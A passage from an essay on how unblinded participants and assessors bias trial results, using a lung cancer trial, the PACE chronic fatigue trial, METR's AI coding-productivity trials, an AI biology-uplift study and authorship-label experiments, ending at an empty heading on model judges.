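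Treatment trials face the same difficulty. *Fungal infection-related mortality versus total mortality as an outcome in trials* notes that an aggressive treatment may prevent deaths from the disease while causing others. The antifungal drug itraconazole, for example, is associated with heart failure, and a trial that counted only deaths from fungal infection would miss any deaths from heart failure that the drug caused. Blinded committees may also help less than trialists hope. *Outcome measures in clinical trials of treatments for acute severe haemorrhage* reports little evidence that they make trials much more accurate.

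### Hospital admission

Hospital admissions are usually recorded accurately, but each one is a doctor's decision. Imagine an open-label trial of a heart drug in which 100 patients from each arm come to an emergency department short of breath. The doctors admit 60 of the control patients but only 51 of the treated patients, because they trust the new drug. The drug appears to cut admissions by 15%, although it had no effect on anyone's breathing. If the doctors were nervous about an unfamiliar drug, they might admit more of the treated patients instead, and the drug would look harmful.

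A blinded committee couldn't correct this result. It could check whether the 51 patients really had heart failure, but it couldn't tell how many patients the doctors would have admitted if they hadn't known the treatment. MetaBLIND found no average bias in such outcomes, though the biases caused by doctors' hopes and worries may cancel out across trials.

### Progression and survival in a cancer trial

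Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Doctors mostly judge progression from scans, so in open-label trials, local investigators and blinded central reviewers often both read the scans. CodeBreaK 200, an open-label lung cancer trial, reported both readings and the number of deaths, so the three can be compared.

The trial randomised 345 patients to sotorasib, a new tablet that targets a particular mutation, or to infusions of docetaxel, an older chemotherapy drug. Many doctors and patients were hoping for sotorasib. Researchers had tried for decades to target this mutation, and Amgen, the manufacturer, had announced promising early results almost a year before the trial enrolled anyone. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2023), described its concerns about the trial in a briefing for its advisers.

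The investigators' readings slightly favoured sotorasib. In their presentation *Sotorasib for KRAS G12C Mutated Locally Advanced or Metastatic Nonsquamous Non-Small Cell*, the FDA reviewers Puthiamadathil, Song and Vellanki (2023) looked at patients whose progression the investigators and the central reviewers had dated differently. The investigators had declared progression first in 46 of 67 patients on docetaxel (69%) and 52 of 89 on sotorasib (58%). Investigators impatient with docetaxel would produce a difference in this direction, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

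According to the blinded reviewers, sotorasib delayed progression, with a hazard ratio of 0.66 (0.51 to 0.86). The median gain was about five weeks, less than the six weeks between scans. It shrank to about five days in an FDA analysis that allowed for progression at any time between scans, but the hazard ratio in that analysis was still 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). The timing of the scans therefore made the size of the gain uncertain, but there was still evidence of a delay.

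Although the reviewers were blinded, their result still depended on what patients and investigators did. Of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel, 23 never started treatment, compared with two of the 171 assigned to sotorasib. Most of the 23 withdrew their consent, and the reviewers had no later scans to read. Another 46 docetaxel patients switched to sotorasib, 19 of them after the investigator had declared progression but before the blinded reviewers had found any. The analysis could include data from those 19 only up to their last scan before switching.

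These 19 patients may have been healthier than the rest. Their median survival after the investigator declared progression was 18.9 months, compared with 11.8 months for the other 27 who switched. Losing healthier patients from the docetaxel arm would exaggerate sotorasib's benefit. The FDA calculated that the result would lose statistical significance if the patients who left or switched early had at least a 50% lower risk of progression than those who remained, but nobody knows whether their risk was that much lower.

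The central readings also involved judgement. In a planned interim analysis, the hazard ratio was 0.80 (0.60 to 1.08). Amgen then raised concerns with the imaging company about discrepancies, and the company re-read selected scans, all from the docetaxel arm. The re-reading added 12 cases of progression and moved the hazard ratio to 0.70 (0.52 to 0.93), which was statistically significant. The FDA objected and recommended a fresh reading of every patient's scans, which the company carried out for the final analysis.

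The hazard ratio for death was 1.01 (0.77 to 1.33), compared with 0.66 for progression, and median survival was 10.6 months with sotorasib and 11.3 with docetaxel. A drug can slow a tumour without lengthening life, so the gap between the two ratios should not be treated as a measure of bias. Switching could also have hidden a survival benefit. The FDA thought this unlikely, because three statistical adjustments for switching gave hazard ratios between 0.95 and 1.03, but it warned that the adjustments rest on strong assumptions.

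*Sotorasib in KRASG12C mutated lung cancer* argues that the trial could neither establish nor rule out a difference in survival, because Amgen had allowed switching and cut planned enrollment from 650 patients to 330. The interval of 0.77 to 1.33 supports that view. Survival was the more trustworthy measurement, but it was too imprecise to show whether the five weeks mattered. In October 2023, the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 2 that nobody could reliably interpret the result on progression (Sava, 2023, *FDA’s ODAC Votes No for Sotorasib in KRAS G12C-Mutated NSCLC*).

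### How far the two readings usually differ

In most cancer trials, local investigators and central reviewers reach very similar results. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* divided the investigators' hazard ratio for progression by the central reviewers' in 92 reports of open-label trials in solid tumours. The pooled ratio was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98), so if the reviewers' hazard ratio were 0.70, the investigators' would be about 0.67. For tumour response, meaning whether the cancer shrank enough to count, the corresponding ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09).

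Results were similar in blood cancers. Tang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review*, found a ratio of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) for progression, and investigators and central reviewers agreed on statistical significance in all 33 comparisons where progression was the main outcome. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* also found only small differences between the two, in 12 trials with 4,915 patients.

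Investigators can be lenient in recording responses without distorting the comparison between arms, if they are similarly lenient in both. In Tang and colleagues' data, the investigators' odds of recording a response were 23% higher than the central reviewers' in the experimental arms and 30% higher in the control arms, and the pooled ratio for the treatment effect was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.14). A trial without a control arm has nothing to offset such leniency, and *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* reports that it inflates results in uncontrolled trials. However, Tang and colleagues found almost no difference between investigators and central reviewers in 29 single-arm trials of blood cancers.

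These small discrepancies are good evidence that investigators seldom misread scans badly in favour of a new drug, but weaker evidence that open-label cancer trials are free of bias. Of 149 reports that described both kinds of reading for progression, only 92 gave usable results from both, and trialists may have been less willing to publish readings that disagreed. Comparing the readings also can't reveal unequal care, because it affects both.

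### Two questions to ask of any endpoint

Calling an endpoint "hard" runs together two questions. Can the assessor change the record, and can knowledge of the arm change the event itself?

| Endpoint | Can the assessor change the record? | Can knowledge of the arm change the event? |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | Hardly | Yes, through extra care, life support or switching |
| Death from a particular cause | Yes, by attributing the death to something else | Yes, in the same ways |
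| Hospital admission | Hardly | Yes, because a doctor decides whether to admit |
| Progression, read by investigators | Yes | Yes, through care and switching |
| Progression, read by blinded reviewers | Yes, but without knowing which arm it helps | Yes, and investigators' decisions also affect which scans exist |

A blinded assessor helps with the first problem but not the second, which requires blinding patients and carers. Where that is impossible, trialists can set rules in advance for rescue treatment, admission and switching, and keep track of deaths among patients who leave the trial. They can also publish what staff did in each arm. Martin and colleagues want intensive care trials to report the number and timing of decisions about life support, so that readers can check whether doctors gave up on patients sooner in one arm than in the other.

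## The PACE trial, where reported and measured outcomes diverged

In the sotorasib trial, the scans favoured the new drug but the number of deaths did not. PACE, a British trial, had a similar split, but its favourable results came mostly from patients who knew their treatment and rated their own symptoms. PACE tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome (CFS), a disabling illness of unknown cause whose main symptom is fatigue that exertion typically worsens. Some researchers regard myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME) as the same illness, hence the combined name ME/CFS.

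### Four arms that nobody could blind

White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy*, randomised 641 patients at six specialist clinics to four arms. Doctors offered every patient specialist medical care, meaning an explanation of the illness, general advice and drugs for symptoms such as insomnia. One arm received only this care, while the other three each also received up to 15 sessions of one of the therapies named in the title.

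Cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT) was based on the assumption that fear and avoidance of activity kept patients ill, so therapists helped them test their fears by gradually doing more. Graded exercise therapy (GET) was based on the assumption that patients were out of condition, and physiotherapists helped them build up their exercise, usually by walking. Adaptive pacing therapy was based on the assumption that a disease limited patients' energy, and patients learned to plan activity and rest within that limit. The trialists added pacing in collaboration with a patients' charity, Action for ME, as they explain in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*.

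Patients can't take part in these therapies without knowing which one they are getting, and the researchers who ran the assessments also knew. To minimize the researchers' bias, White and colleagues had patients rate the primary outcomes themselves. They also blinded the statistician. But self-rating only replaced unblinded researchers with unblinded patients.

The primary outcomes were a fatigue questionnaire scored from 0 to 33, where higher is worse, and a physical function questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better. After a year, average fatigue was 20.3 with CBT and 20.6 with GET, compared with 23.1 with pacing and 23.8 with specialist care alone.

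### The reported and measured results on one scale

White and colleagues also measured how far patients could walk in six minutes. The table below shows each therapy's adjusted difference from specialist care alone, divided by the standard deviation at one year. Positive numbers favour the therapy. The intervals for walking are approximate because they come from the published P values.

| Outcome at one year | CBT | GET | Pacing |
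|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, self-rated | 0.46 (0.25 to 0.68) | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.68) | 0.10 (−0.13 to 0.33) |
| Physical function, self-rated | 0.29 (0.08 to 0.50) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.56) | −0.14 (−0.34 to 0.06) |
| Six-minute walk | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.16) | 0.34 (0.16 to 0.52) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.12) |

Patients who received CBT said they could do more, but they walked no farther than patients who had received specialist care alone. The gap between the reported and measured results is 0.30 standard deviations. Treating the two results as independent gives an interval from about 0.04 to 0.57, so chance is not a very good explanation for the gap.

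For GET, the walking test results were consistent with patients' reports of their physical function. But the test is only partly objective, because the distance depends on effort and the researchers running it knew each patient's treatment. GET patients had also spent months practising walking and learning that exertion was safe, so some may have pushed themselves harder. On average, they walked 35 metres farther than patients who received specialist care alone, when the average patient walked about 350 metres.

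Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, who are critics of the trial, examined three more measured outcomes in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018). Using summary figures from later PACE publications, they found no significant difference between the arms in fitness (estimated from a step test), days of work lost, or the share of patients receiving illness or disability benefits. The share receiving benefits rose in every arm.

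The tests compare all four arms at once, so they don't give an effect for each therapy. But their results can be used to calculate how much of the variation between patients the treatment arm accounts for. It accounted for about 4% of the variation in each self-rated outcome and 2% in walking, but only 0.3% in fitness and 0.1% in lost work. If the therapies did nothing, chance would produce about 0.5%.

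The fitness result is the biggest problem for GET, which was supposed to work by reversing a loss of fitness. But that analysis included only 429 patients, and its result is compatible with a true improvement as large as the one on the walking test. Employment and welfare benefits are less direct measures of health. Someone who feels moderately better may still not find an employer who will take her on for ten hours a week, or may be wary of giving up benefits she could need again.

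### The argument over scoring

The trialists also changed how they scored the primary outcomes, and the dispute over this change is often confused with the one about blinding. The original protocol counted how many patients crossed a threshold for improvement. The trialists replaced this count with average scores in a plan dated May 2010, according to *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise*. They had finished collecting data that January, though they say nobody had yet examined the outcomes.

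Under the original definition, Wilshire and colleagues found that 20% of CBT patients and 21% of GET patients improved, compared with 10% of those given specialist care alone. The P values were 0.015 and 0.010, which just miss the threshold of 0.008 they used to allow for six planned comparisons. In their reply, *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) said it would have been appropriate to allow for two comparisons, and both results would pass that test.

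The critics are right that trialists shouldn't change outcomes so late without a strong reason. But a doubling of the improvement rate isn't much evidence that the therapies failed. Neither scoring method helps assess bias, because both rely on the same questionnaires from the same unblinded patients.

### The case for asking patients

Sharpe and colleagues point out that doctors diagnose chronic fatigue syndrome from what patients say, because no reliable objective measure of it exists. On this view, some outcomes are subjective by nature. A treatment that made a patient less exhausted would have helped her even if her walking speed didn't change, and only she could report the improvement. Vink and Partyka-Vink (2025), in *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, reply that researchers can now measure the effects of exertion objectively, with exercise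 and grip-strength tests. Such tests may detect poor physical recovery, but they can't measure how tired a patient feels.

The trialists also gave little weight to most of the measured outcomes. Wilshire and colleagues say the trialists dismissed them as unimportant or unreliable. Missing data do weaken the walking test, because 24% to 31% of patients in each arm had no result at one year, compared with 4% to 8% for the questionnaires. If the 50 missing GET patients would have walked about 78 metres less than similar patients in the control arm, GET's advantage would disappear. That could happen if the patients who felt worst skipped the test.

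Missing data are a much less convincing explanation for the CBT result. The 38 missing CBT patients would have had to walk nearly 140 metres farther than similar control patients for the benefit to match the one in self-rated function.

Sharpe and colleagues also argue that the reported benefits don't look like bias, because patients answered specific questions about fatigue and function up to six months after therapy, and most of the secondary outcomes showed the same pattern. The delay is some evidence against bias, although patients could have a booster session at 36 weeks, only 16 weeks before the final assessment. The agreement between questionnaires is weaker evidence because, as Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) observe in their rejoinder, *Response*, bias tends to push all of a patient's self-reports in the same direction.

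### What the pacing arm can rule out

The trialists' best evidence that bias doesn't explain the reported benefits is the pacing arm. Pacing patients had as many therapy sessions as the CBT and GET patients, and 85% of them were satisfied with their treatment, compared with 50% of those who had specialist care alone. If a therapist's attention or patients' gratitude were enough to raise scores, pacing should have raised them too. Wilshire and colleagues cite the review that found an exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations in unblinded patients' reports, which is larger than any benefit in PACE, but that figure comes mostly from trials that compared a treatment with no treatment.

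Expectations before treatment don't explain the results either. Once they knew their treatment, 72% of patients assigned to pacing were confident it would help, compared with 70% for GET and 57% for CBT. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that if such expectations had biased the ratings, pacing should have done best, but it did worst.

However, the trialists measured expectations only before therapy began. Wilshire and colleagues report that the manual for GET patients called the therapy "one of the most effective therapy strategies currently known", and that the CBT manual made similar claims. Pacing patients read no such claims. Their therapy aimed to help them adapt to an illness they could not reverse by changing their behaviour, so they had less reason to report improvement.

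CBT raises a further difficulty because part of its purpose is to change how patients think about their symptoms. A patient who learns to pay less attention to fatigue may suffer less from it, or she may feel as tired as before but choose a milder answer on the questionnaire. Her score can't show which of these happened.

So the pacing arm makes it unlikely that attention or initial enthusiasm produced the benefits, but it does not rule out bias from what patients learned during CBT and GET.

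### How the problem reached the NICE guideline

NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, recommended CBT and GET in 2007. In October 2021 it revised its guideline to advise against GET and allow CBT only as a supportive therapy.

NICE's reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome. Randomised trials start with a high rating, which reviewers lower for flaws such as a risk of bias. They lowered the ratings for the main results supporting CBT and GET because the trials were unblinded and the outcomes were subjective. Critics had made this point for years. *The Updated NICE Guidance Exposed the Serious Flaws* cites Edwards, who considered this combination the key flaw in PACE's design, and a 2019 review by Ahmed and colleagues that found performance and detection bias in the trial.

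Blinding was not the only reason for the change, so the guideline isn't a clean example of what happens when reviewers take the lack of blinding seriously. Peter White, who led PACE, and 50 co-authors later published a list of eight "anomalies" in NICE's process. According to Vink and Partyka-Vink, one complaint was that NICE had marked down trials for not requiring every patient to have post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after exertion. More than 80% of PACE patients had reported it on entry, but the trial defined it loosely, as feeling ill after exertion.

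Like the reported benefits of GET in PACE, the survey evidence of harm comes from patients who knew their treatment and rated themselves. Wilshire and colleagues cite 11 patient surveys in which, on average, 54% of respondents said that graded exercise had made them worse. In PACE, 6% of GET patients had a serious deterioration, compared with 9% of those who received specialist care alone. The trial's GET programme may have been gentler than programmes elsewhere, so its safety record may not apply to them. But the surveys had no control arm, so anyone who distrusts the reported benefits in PACE for lack of blinding should be at least as cautious about the surveys.

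### Whether MetaBLIND rescues the trial

Defenders of PACE can also cite MetaBLIND, which found little average bias when patients knew their treatment and reported their own outcomes. If its central estimate applied to PACE, the bias would be about 0.05 standard deviations and most of the reported benefit would be real.

Critics can answer that a failure to find a bias doesn't show that there isn't one. At the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval, the bias would be about 0.27 standard deviations, which is nearly all of CBT's benefit in physical function and more than half of its benefit in fatigue. MetaBLIND also included only questions that had some blinded trials, which largely ruled out months of talking therapy or exercise. Its result is a reason not to assume that the lack of blinding explains the whole benefit, but we can't use it to work out how large the bias was in PACE.

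### Telling biased reports from a real effect

When patients report an improvement that no measurement confirms, their reports may be biased, or the treatment may have improved something that nobody measured. A migraine drug, for example, can work without making people fitter. The gap is more informative when the theory behind the treatment predicts that the measured outcome will change. CBT and GET were both supposed to work by getting patients to do more, but neither clearly improved fitness, and CBT did not clearly improve walking. These results are evidence against that explanation of how the treatments work, and weaker evidence against the claim that patients felt less tired.

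A better trial would measure everyday activity directly. According to Wilshire and colleagues, PACE patients wore activity monitors only at the start, so nobody knows whether those who reported doing more were actually more active. Having patients wear monitors for several weeks before and after treatment would have tested this, and the results would have depended less on effort during one short test.

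Monitors can't measure fatigue, so the trial would also have to vary what patients expect. Researchers could randomise patients to GET or to another therapy with equal contact, then randomise each group again to hear either an encouraging or a neutral, but truthful, account of the evidence for their treatment. If patients improved with GET whichever account they heard, the exercise would probably be responsible. If they improved mainly after the encouraging account, whichever therapy they had, expectation would be responsible.

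Expectation can make people feel better as well as report feeling better, so one ambiguity would remain. Survey researchers partly address this by asking respondents to rate fictional people, described briefly, as well as themselves. Suppose a patient rates a fictional woman who has to lie down after a shower as severely fatigued before treatment, but as moderately fatigued a year later. The patient's standard has changed, which may explain some of the improvement in her own score. If her ratings of the fictional people stay the same while her own score improves, her report is better evidence that she is less tired, though she could still be adjusting her answers about herself to please her therapist.

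## Two trials of AI assistance in which participants knew their arm

In PACE, the reported and measured outcomes were different things, so patients could have felt less tired without walking any farther. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison, because the researchers asked developers about the same thing they measured, how long the work took. They ran this trial of AI coding tools at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The developers believed AI had made them faster, but their recorded times showed that it had made them slower. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR has since tried to repeat the trial with newer ones.

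### How METR assigned and timed the work

Sixteen experienced developers each worked on an open-source project (software whose code is public) that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI, so every developer worked in both arms. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

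The developers recorded their own active time on each task, which could seriously bias the results of an unblinded trial. They usually recorded their screens as well. For tasks with recordings, the length of the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own figures.

They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On average, the AI tasks took 34% longer, but the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in that arm. Becker and colleagues allowed for this with a regression:

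log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. The adjusted slowdown was 19%, and METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. A method that allows for the small number of developers gave a somewhat wider interval, so the evidence that AI slowed the developers at all is not overwhelming.

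### Why the developers thought they were faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated the cut at 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, but the estimate from their records was 119. Dividing 0.80 by 1.19 gives 0.67, which can be read much like an ROR. The time they believed they had needed with AI was about a third lower than the time estimated from their records. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they were wrong to think AI had sped them up.

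The developers recorded the time for individual tasks accurately enough, but they misjudged the effect of AI, which required imagining how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Comparing their own average times with and without AI would not have helped much. A typical developer did about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and the forecast times had a standard deviation of roughly 70 minutes, so the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 36 minutes. A 19% slowdown adds only about 20 minutes to a typical task.

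This explains why developers could easily be wrong, but not why they mostly erred in favour of AI. They may have kept their initial optimism, or mistaken easier work for faster work. Some said that using AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Rush about the gap, and Rush replied that the study did not fully explain it.

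The developers overestimated how much AI would help, but they seem to have had some idea of where it would help most. On the tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it didn't slow them down.

### How knowing the arm can change a recorded time

Like doctors in an unblinded trial, developers may work differently when they know the assignment, and an accurate clock will record the difference.

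Several developers in the METR trial said taking part had led them to overuse AI. Overuse would make the slowdown larger than in ordinary work. Developers who said they were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it normally, but the data were too sparse to show a clear difference.

The developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh and the AI tasks in the evening, working with AI would look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out. The developers may have done more work on the AI tasks, since they wrote 47% more code on them relative to the forecast time (P=0.16). But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others.

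Unfinished tasks could cause a larger error. Suppose a developer must do four tasks without AI, two that would take one hour each and two that would take three, and abandons the long ones. The average recorded time falls from two hours to one. If similar tasks take an average of 1.5 hours with AI, AI will appear to add 50% to the time when it actually saves 25%.

There was little sign of this in the first trial. Developers did not get to seven tasks without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, but METR reviewed these and found no connection with the arm each task was assigned to. Developers who finished all their tasks still took 21% longer with AI.

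### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' result is far from the 19% slowdown in the first trial. Assuming the two estimates are independent, a change this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, six of the original 16 developers did not return, so the two groups were not the same.

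Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, nevertheless describe the new data as an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some developers.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 60% on the other half. If the developer submits only the first half, the measured saving will be 10%, although the saving across all the work is 35%.

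Developers choose which tasks to submit before the coin flip, knowing that they may have to work without AI, so this problem does not come from knowing the arm. Similarly, some patients refuse to join a trial because they might get a placebo, and blinding doesn't prevent that. The comparison remains fair for the tasks that developers submit, but it gives the wrong answer for their work as a whole.

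Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI, which biases the comparison itself. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers also increasingly used agents, AI tools that work unattended for a while, and did something else while they waited, which made it difficult for them to report how long each task had taken. Time had been a fairly objective outcome when people worked on one thing at a time, but reporting it now required more judgement.

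METR thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models make developers materially faster, but calls the trial's method unreliable. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20% after allowing for missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large speed-ups, so the estimate shows how much selection might matter and is not a best guess.

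METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which researchers set the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### A laboratory trial with blinded assessors

Some researchers worry that AI models could help beginners acquire biological skills they might misuse. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five practical tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

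The participants knew their arm, but the people who assessed their work did not. Instruments measured most of the outcomes, and the researchers compared the readings with fixed thresholds. Blinded staff checked the figures that participants submitted themselves. Samples carried codes, and staff interspersed the two arms' samples before testing them. Only the two couriers who collected the samples knew the assignments, and they took no part in the assessment or analysis.

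The researchers lowered one threshold for success after the study had ended. They were still blinded to which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have picked the new threshold to favour either arm.

Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it by three quarters. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

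In a later, unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than the same result on 22 separate tests would be, because someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones.

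Blinded assessment doesn't remove performance bias. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before they were randomly assigned, so those in the internet arm knew what help they weren't getting and might have become discouraged. There is little sign that they did, since 12 of them dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 in the AI arm, and the two arms reported similar effort and frustration.

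Hong and colleagues also asked participants in weeks 2 and 8 how much they thought AI helped. Those who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those who didn't came to think it would have helped them more. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Novices whose samples fail get clear evidence that the advice they followed was not enough. Developers who finish a task don't find out how long it would have taken without AI, which may be why those in METR's trial hardly changed their minds.

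AI looked much more helpful when the biology tasks were on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that it made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The difference from the laboratory result probably has more to do with the tasks than with blinding, since participants in both kinds of trial know whether they are using AI. Even an accurate, objective score on a computer task can be a poor guide to what someone can do in a laboratory.

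### What each kind of evidence would have shown alone

| Trial | From participants' reports alone | From the measured outcome alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, early 2025 | AI cut the time by about 20% | AI added 19% to the time (2% to 39%) |
| Novices in the laboratory, mid-2025 | AI users grew less convinced that it helped, and the others grew more convinced that it would | No clear difference in completing the core sequence; 1.42 times the success on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

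If METR had relied on the developers' reports, it would have published a speed-up. Expert forecasts would have seemed to confirm it, since economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Developers were slower when they were allowed to use AI, even though they were free to ignore it whenever it slowed them down. The recorded times alone don't explain this, but the developers' reports suggest that they didn't notice the slowdown and so had no reason to stop using AI.

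In the laboratory trial, participants' reports could not have shown whether AI helped, because opinions in the two arms moved in opposite directions. The measured results were also inconclusive. They make a very large average benefit unlikely but don't show that AI was useless, and they apply only to the models of mid-2025.

Surveys are still much cheaper than trials. METR (2026) published one in May in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been. That memory may have made them more cautious, but they still had no better way than other respondents to know how long their work would have taken without AI.

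## Raters and model judges who are told the source of an answer

Researchers can show raters the same text under different names, so any difference in the scores, apart from chance, comes from the names. In METR's trial, by contrast, the developers may have worked differently once they knew whether they could use AI. Even the medical trials with two sets of assessors rarely isolated the effect of knowing the treatment, because the blinded and unblinded assessors often examined patients in different ways.

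### Why researchers use false labels

The most complete experiments compare three conditions. Some raters see no author label, some see the correct label, and some see swapped labels, so they believe that a person wrote the model's text and a model wrote the person's.

Raters may score a model's text lower when it is correctly labeled than when it has no label because the label prompts them to look harder for the mistakes models tend to make, and they find real ones. Their lower scores would then be more accurate rather than biased. Putting the AI label on a person's text tests this explanation. If raters lower their scores just as much, the explanation fails, because the text contains no mistakes made by a model.

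In an invented example, raters who see no labels give a person's text 7 points and a model's text 6. With true labels the scores are 7.5 and 5.5, a gap of 2. With swapped labels both texts get 6.5, a gap of 0. Averaging the two gaps cancels out the effect of the labels and leaves the difference in quality, which is 1 point. Half the difference between the gaps is the effect of the labels, which is also 1 point. Someone who saw only the scores with true labels could not tell how much of the 2-point gap came from a difference in quality.

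### People who are told the author

Researchers have known for years that people rate work lower when they believe a machine made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when the paintings were labelled "AI-generated". In another, done before modern language models existed, readers preferred news articles they thought a person had written.

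Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran all three conditions. Raymond Queneau's 1947 book retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the incident in the same 30 styles. 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and picked the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. Thirteen models did the same task.

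| Share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Among people, swapping the labels moved the share by 13.7 percentage points. Without labels, they slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, and true labels removed that preference. True labels multiplied the odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 0.74, which is close to the RORs that Wood and colleagues and BRANDO found for subjective outcomes. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. These readers were biased against the new kind of author, whereas unblinded assessors in medicine usually favour the new treatment. This difference supports the idea that a rater's hopes and suspicions determine the direction of the bias.

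Each choice in this experiment involved both labels, so it can't show whether the AI label lowered people's opinion or the human label raised it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by asking 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with some help from AI.

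Fallacious comments scored 2.40 on average without a label and 2.53 with an AI label, but 3.35 with a human label. The labels had little effect on the scores of sound comments. In this experiment, people became lenient towards bad arguments when they thought a person had made them, but they weren't especially harsh on AI. They also finished sooner when the label named a person as the main author (25 minutes compared with 28), which suggests that they checked the reasoning less carefully.

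*Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) found no systematic effect of authorship labels on average ratings. It randomised 254 people to read a very short story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with no author given. Readers did think the story had taken much longer to write when they believed a person had written it. The result is useful because Todasco registered the analysis in advance, but the experiment was small. If the three groups were about equal, each had around 85 people, and a comparison between two groups of that size would detect a shift as large as Haverals and Martin's (about 0.31 standard deviations) only about half the time. Todasco's readers also saw a single story, with no other text to compare it with.

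Leaving out the label may not blind people. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that annotators preferred human writing when they could clearly recognise it, and otherwise tended to favour text from a model. This resembles a drug trial in which side effects reveal who is taking the drug. The finding is weaker evidence of bias than a result from swapped labels, because the model's text may be easiest to recognise when it is worst, and annotators may then prefer the human text for its quality.

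### Model judges who are told the author

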